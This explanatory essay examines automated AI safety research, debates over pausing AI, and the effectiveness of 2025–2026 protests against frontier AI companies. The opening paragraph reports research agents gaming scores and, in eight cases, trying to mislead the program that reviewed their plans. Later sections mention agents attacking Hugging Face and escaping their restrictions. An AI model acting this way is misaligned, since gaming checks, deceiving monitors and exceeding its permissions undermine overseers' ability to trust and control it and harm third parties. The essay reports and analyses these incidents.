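The researchers caught 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. That is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might succeed.

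In a final experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison favours the automated method, because the agent used the same kind of audit to choose its solutions. The result also complicates the case of protesters who want to ban recursive self-improvement, because a less capable AI helped train a more capable one to make it safer. A broad ban would prohibit this work along with the work the protesters fear.

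### What can a few more people add?

If AI agents can do a day's research for less than a human's daily pay, hiring another person to try training methods against an existing test is worth much less than it was in 2023. Organisations that hire safety researchers already expect to need fewer junior people who mainly run experiments. The next 1,000 person-years may therefore not achieve as much as the last 1,000, which matters to anyone relying on the sum above.

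Other kinds of work may become more valuable. The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure, so each good new test gives them another problem they can work on cheaply. People still have to decide which behaviour matters, notice failures that no test covers, and check that a better score reflects a better model. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first weakness of their approach, because the agents have nothing to aim at without a test.

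The most dangerous problems may also be the hardest to hand over to AI agents. When a task has no clear test, a person has to judge whether an agent's research is sound, and may miss its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, warn that automated researchers could be dangerous for this reason. A few people who could reliably check such work might matter more than hundreds who produce more of it.

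Some of the work isn't technical. Chinese and American inspectors would need to trust each other, which nobody can automate, and someone has to persuade legislators to require a test once it exists. On balance, recent results strengthen the case for putting a few people in well-chosen roles and weaken the case for simply adding researchers.

### Is it too late for research?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the whole effort is on course to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the study of alignment to alchemy, which had clever people and plenty of recipes but lacked the theory to make them work. Engineers usually learn from failures, and even experienced ones have lost space probes and nuclear reactors. With superintelligence, they argue, no one would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. They want governments to agree to stop its development everywhere.

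They have acted on this view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, spent most of its first two decades on technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it was putting policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

The results of 2025 and 2026 don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. Lower rates of deception in today's models are welcome, but they expect methods that work on weak systems to fail on one that can outthink its makers, and no experiment on a weak system can rule that out. But confidence that research will fail also needs evidence, and nobody can know that it will come too late without knowing how hard the problem is and when superintelligence will arrive.

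Yampolskiy is also pessimistic about whether people can control a superintelligence, yet he wants the research to continue. He writes that whether the problem has a solution is one of the field's open questions, and that "not trying is the first step towards failure." A proof that control is impossible would also be useful, because it would be the best argument anyone could give a government for a ban.

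Research and a pause can also make each other more useful. Suppose that alignment needs 10,000 person-years of work, that 1,100 people are working on it, and that superintelligence is three years away. They would complete 3,300 person-years, about a third of the total. Doubling the workforce would give 6,600, and a two-year pause without new workers would give 5,500. Doing both would give 11,000, which is enough. The example is too simple, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and adding people cannot speed them up. That makes extra time even more valuable compared with extra staff. But a pause without research would leave governments with no sound basis for ending it.

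Safety research and campaigning compete for some donors and some unusually capable people. They can also conflict when a company cites its safety team as a reason to continue development. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to worry about that, since a government that believes researchers have the problem under control is less likely to stop development. Researchers can reduce this danger by stating publicly what their methods cannot do, as Evan Hubinger did when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

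## Do the protests change anything?

Campaigning takes some money and skilled people away from safety research, so it matters whether protests work. They could change companies' behaviour, public opinion or the law, and the protesters differ over which to aim for. Michaël Trazzi's marches mainly address the chief executives. Max Blair, another organiser of Stop the AI Race, said before the September march that politicians and company leaders were starting to move but that "we need a groundswell of public support", according to KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). Jacob Coxon told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

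### Have companies responded?

Good evidence that a protest changed a company would be an internal document, an executive's admission, or a concession that only the protesters had asked for. So far, the evidence is mostly the timing of protests and company decisions.

| Protest | What a company did afterwards | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025: hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for a conditional pause | In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined | An interviewer asked him |
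| 3 March 2026: about three dozen people at OpenAI, against its Pentagon contract | That week OpenAI sought more safeguards in the contract | Customers were threatening to leave |
| 11 July 2026: march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | In August OpenAI paused part of its training | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 17 September 2026: march to OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | OpenAI paused more work and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Agents had escaped their restrictions, and the model had done badly in safety tests |
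| 19 November 2026: rallies and a blockade at Anthropic | On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a legal speed limit | He had been calling for slower development since 12 September |

The July march did not necessarily cause OpenAI to stop some training in August. OpenAI's report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, so the attack began on the day of the march. The attack would have given OpenAI good reason to stop the training even if nobody had marched. Amodei first called for slower development five days before the September march, so that march cannot have prompted him.

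Protests have also become so frequent that most decisions will come soon after one. Between 11 July and 30 November, about 74% of days fell within a month after a protest at a frontier company's San Francisco office. An announcement on a randomly chosen day in that period would therefore have had about a three in four chance of seeming to respond to protesters.

The best evidence that the protests had an effect is OpenAI's Pentagon contract. OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as the main supplier of AI to the American military, and the protesters objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, OpenAI was reportedly renegotiating that week because its first safeguards had not reassured the public. The concession matched the protesters' complaint, but OpenAI was under other pressure too. Reddit posts about quitting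 ChatGPT were getting tens of thousands of upvotes, and Amodei claimed in a leaked memo that OpenAI cared about "placating employees", though he was a rival and later apologised for the memo's tone. The three dozen protesters were probably a small part of the pressure on OpenAI.

A boycott can punish one company for a particular decision, but this one sent customers to another frontier company, which is awkward for anyone who wants all the companies to stop. Many of the protesters told Platformer that they had recently given up ChatGPT, and several were already loyal to Claude.

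Companies have said very little to the protesters. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reported that Guido Reichstadter delivered a letter for Amodei on the first day of his hunger strike. Amodei never answered. OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's questions about the March protest. When Stop AI sang outside Anthropic two days before the company's listing, Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

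Employees have been almost as quiet. Platformer's reporter watched people he took to be OpenAI staff walk past the March protest "studiously avoiding eye contact". Coxon joined the protesters only after he had resigned, so his case doesn't show that they persuaded him. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company that publicly gave in to protesters would invite more protests. But no company has promised the conditional pause, the demand most closely tied to the marches.

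### The backlash in Anthropic's prospectus

In August Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would be investors about AI backlash* described reports that Anthropic would list public resistance as a business risk. The company did so, warning that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning is about how people might react to a future accident, possibly at another company, and not about the protesters already outside the office.

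Anthropic was more specific about data centres. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, it told investors that opposition to building them had become more organised and coordinated between jurisdictions, and that its prominence might draw attention to projects linked to it. It also said it was expanding its data centre network abroad to reduce its exposure to American risks, which include power failures and new regulations as well as local moratoriums. This is the clearest sign so far that public resistance can influence a frontier company's plans.

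Opponents of a data centre have leverage because the developer needs land, electricity and usually a permit. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of those projects would have run into trouble anyway. Still, a march past Anthropic's office delays nothing of comparable value, because the company needs no local permission to train a model.

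Investors did not seem worried by the protests on 19 November. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83, according to Common Dreams' *Stop the Tech Oligarchs*, and they ended the day 17% higher.

### What did the public already think?

To show that marches changed people's minds, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after, and find a bigger change among people who had heard about the marches. The main American polls do not allow this comparison because their questions differ.

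| Poll | When and whom | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute / YouGov | August 2023, 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| CBS News / YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Several questions on AI's risks, benefits and pace | Most would slow it down; very few would stop it |
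| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC / Washington Post / Ipsos | Published October 2026, adults | Is AI good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

The 2023 figure comes from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, and the AP-NORC figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two results, 72% and 64%, don't show a fall, because the AP-NORC poll offered "about right" as an answer, which people who were fairly content could choose.

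Public support for slowing AI development was already high before the marches of 2026. In spring 2023, before PauseAI's first rally, a poll of 2,444 American adults found that 51% supported pausing some AI research and 25% opposed it. People tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, but *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that a 2023 survey still found 65.9% support for a slowdown when it reversed the wording. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points over two years, to 63%, also before the 2026 marches.

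People who want AI development to slow down don't necessarily want a pause, let alone a ban. Most people surveyed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone who holds both views might accept Amodei's proposal for a slower pace, or a treaty that also binds China, but is unlikely to support Stop AI's permanent ban.

The active protesters are a tiny minority, but many more people worry about AI, at least in the United States. In the October poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *Dream machine* (2026) is sceptical of the backlash, arguing that a "vocal minority" of artists and heavy internet users dominates the debate while most people quietly adopt the technology.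 It cites a survey in 26 countries in which 55% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, up from 52% in 2022. But people's use of a product is weak evidence about how fast its makers should improve it.

Even if a march moved opinion slightly, ordinary polls would probably miss it. When support is near 64%, two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four points by chance. A pollster would need about 36,000 people in each poll to detect a one-point change reliably. More frequent polling would help. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a weekly American survey that asked the same question for 82 weeks, so that researchers could compare answers before and after an event. Average support for AI development never fell below the middle of the survey's seven-point scale, which again suggests that many Americans want AI but want it more slowly.

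Many people already favour slowing down, so protesters may gain more by getting supporters to act than by persuading the rest. Few Americans yet see AI as a party issue. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A politician who ignores AI therefore risks little unless voters start to choose candidates by their position on it. A protest movement could succeed by making AI more important to voters, even if the answers in the table stayed the same.

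### Have lawmakers listened?

The best evidence that the protests affect law would be officials citing them in a bill, a hearing or a vote. The September march ended at San Francisco's City Hall. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, the marchers wanted the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the city's supervisors to proclaim a local emergency over AI. Neither appears to have done so.

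The request had some precedent. California lets a city declare an emergency over "extreme peril" to people or property within its borders, and in February 2020 San Francisco Mayor London Breed declared one over Covid before the city had confirmed a case among its residents. But these powers help a city do things like hire nurses quickly or open shelters. They would not let a mayor stop a company from training a model in another state, so the declaration would have been mostly symbolic.

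This autumn, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills to make AI safer for children and workers and ordered faster work on safeguards, including a "kill switch". According to the Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (2026), public anxiety had surged after Coxon resigned, and by then company leaders had asked for a slowdown too. Dozens of people protested at OpenAI's developer conference around the same time, but their complaints were about surveillance, weapons and rents. There is no sign that Newsom was responding to them.

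Protest groups seem to have had more success with lawmakers when they also wrote letters and made phone calls. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind in London over the missing safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise in an open letter released by PauseAI. That summer, PauseAI and other groups also organised calls urging American senators to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so no single group's calls can have decided the result.

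The groups face well-funded opponents. Platformer reported that by March 2026 political funds supporting the AI industry had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as funds favouring regulation. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable in August to push for federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). It organised the walkout of 20 October across 50 cities and campuses, two weeks before the midterm elections. Congress will now pass to the Democrats, and Africanews expects it to examine Anthropic more closely, though nobody can say how many people based their vote on AI.

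Governments are worth the protesters' effort because they can get frontier models withdrawn, which no march has come close to doing. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

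### What rain reveals about protests

People usually protest where others already agree with them, so if a town with a big rally later votes for the protesters' side, the rally may have changed nothing. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to separate the effect of rallies from the support that already existed.

On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places. Madestam and colleagues compared counties that had been about equally likely to get rain that day, so luck largely determined which had a dry rally and a bigger crowd. Any later difference between the wet and dry counties was therefore probably due to the rallies.

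Dry counties had stronger local Tea Party groups afterwards, more conservative opinions, and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Members of Congress from places with bigger rallies also voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought the Republicans roughly seven to fourteen votes. This supports the view that a protest matters mainly for what attendees do next, such as starting a group and talking to neighbours. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in San Francisco in July, similarly thought demonstrations alone might not be enough but could lead people to contact their representatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

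It would be a serious mistake to expect AI protests to produce votes at the same rate, which would make a march of 400 people worth 2,800 to 5,600 votes. The Tea Party had several hundred thousand people out on one day, friendly television coverage, and a party whose candidates its supporters could vote for. The AI protest most like it is Irreplaceable's walkout, which took place in many cities at once, shortly before an election. But only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, and if every site had drawn as many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

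The Tea Party may also have been unusual. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons (2024) examined 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022. The protests prompted a lot of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd clearly changed attitudes. For the rest, the abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, reports "precise null effects" on public opinion and voting, which means the data were good enough to rule out large effects. Several of those movements were far bigger than the one against AI companies.

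Small protests can still attract attention. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* compares AI protests with the campaigns against genetically modified food, in which small groups got a lot of press coverage and sudden "trigger events" turned European opinion towards regulation. Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face look like such events. If they are, the marches may matter most because they build a group that newly worried people can join. The same comparison suggests that campaigns aimed directly at companies are unlikely to stop AI.

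### Marches or blockades?

A tactic such as Stop AI's blockades can attract attention and lose sympathy at the same time, a problem Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) call *The Activist's Dilemma*. In their six experiments, people read about protests for causes such as animal rights or opposition to abortion. When the protesters blocked a road or damaged property, readers of all political views supported the movement less, and in five experiments they also supported the cause less. Readers saw these protesters as immoral and felt they had little in common with them.

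The damage may not spread to other groups in the same movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on animal rights and climate change with 2,772 people in all. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical flank, a part of the movement with more extreme demands or tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics had this effect, but radical demands did not. By this result, Stop AI's blockades might make a conditional pause look moderate, but its call for a permanent ban would not.

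Evidence from real protests is somewhat more favorable to disruption than the experiments are. In April 2022, when climate activists were blocking oil terminals in Britain, Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* compared three surveys of about 2,000 people each and found no drop in support for climate policies. Queer Science Lab's *Radical protests help bring people* describes a later study of the disruptive group Just Stop Oil and the moderate Friends of the Earth. After a week of motorway blockades in November 2022, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, though this does not rule out other causes.

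These findings can be reconciled. Readers in an experiment judge a group minutes after learning what it did, while surveys measure what people think about the climate days or weeks later. People can dislike activists who block a road without changing their minds about oil. In newer experiments, participants again judged disruptive climate activists more harshly and supported their group less, but the effects on the cause were mixed, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found short-term harm to an animal rights cause, but cites later research in which the backlash faded.

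The radical flank effect depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Participants in an experiment can do this because they read a description of each group. A San Franciscan who saw the news on 19 November, however, would have heard of a "Stop RSI" rally and a "Stop AI" blockade at the same door on the same day, and perhaps remembered "Stop the AI Race" from September. Reichstadter of Stop AI had also joined Stop the AI Race's protest in March, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Moderate organisers who hope to benefit from the contrast would do better to choose a different day and a more distinctive name.

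Academic experts think public support for the cause matters too. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 of them about disruptive tactics. For well-known causes, 69% thought disruption was effective if the cause was popular, but only 30% thought so if it was unpopular, according to Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest*. Slowing AI down is a well-known and popular cause, but stopping it for good is probably an unpopular one. Stop AI uses disruption, the riskier tactic, to demand a permanent stop.

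All this concerns peaceful disruption. Gizmodo mentions reports of gunshots and at least one Molotov cocktail linked to opposition to AI and data centres. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the American civil rights era, *Agenda Seeding*, found that nonviolent protests led by Black Americans moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them away. A movement that asks companies to stop endangering people has even more to lose from violence.

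Nobody seems to have published a survey experiment on protests against AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes fairly close, because it asked people whether they supported "public campaigns to slow down AI development". But it averaged the answers with those to two questions about regulation and did not mention any tactic. A better test would be cheap to run. Researchers could show some people a news report about a lawful march, others a report about a blockade, others both and the rest neither, then ask everyone separately about each protest group and about a pause in AI development. Until then, the case for or against Stop AI's tactics rests on evidence from movements that opposed oil companies and farmers.

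### Extinction or jobs?

The groups also disagree about what to say. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Similarly, in the October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

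But a third of the country is a lot of people for such an extreme claim, and survey answers may not predict who turns up to protest. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office for Irreplaceable's broad message in October, while over 100 came to Anthropic's in November, when the main demand was a ban on recursive self-improvement. The comparison is rough, because the second protest coincided with the biggest share offering in history. Still, Coxon's warning about extinction reached more people than any of the marches, which suggests that the speaker and the timing can matter more than the theme.

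The jobs message also has limits. In a March 2024 experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some people that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive within a few years, and told others that it was further off. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those who heard it was close were not much more alarmed and hardly changed what they wanted from government. This suggests that telling people the threat is close adds less than campaigners might hope. The experiment varied only the timing, so it doesn't show that jobs are the wrong subject.

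Protesters can combine several messages. Engagious, an American research firm, played arguments about AI to conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026 while participants turned dials to show their reactions. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the argument that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so this result is only suggestive. But the order makes sense, because each step gives listeners a reason to take the next one seriously.

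A popular message can also lead to a law that doesn't address the risk of extinction. Outside the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, speakers talked about pensions, workers' bargaining power and a share of AI's profits. Congress could meet all of those demands without restricting recursive self-improvement. The crowd at Anthropic chanted "human control" the same day, and for someone who mainly fears extinction, that may be a better slogan than either jobs or extinction. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.
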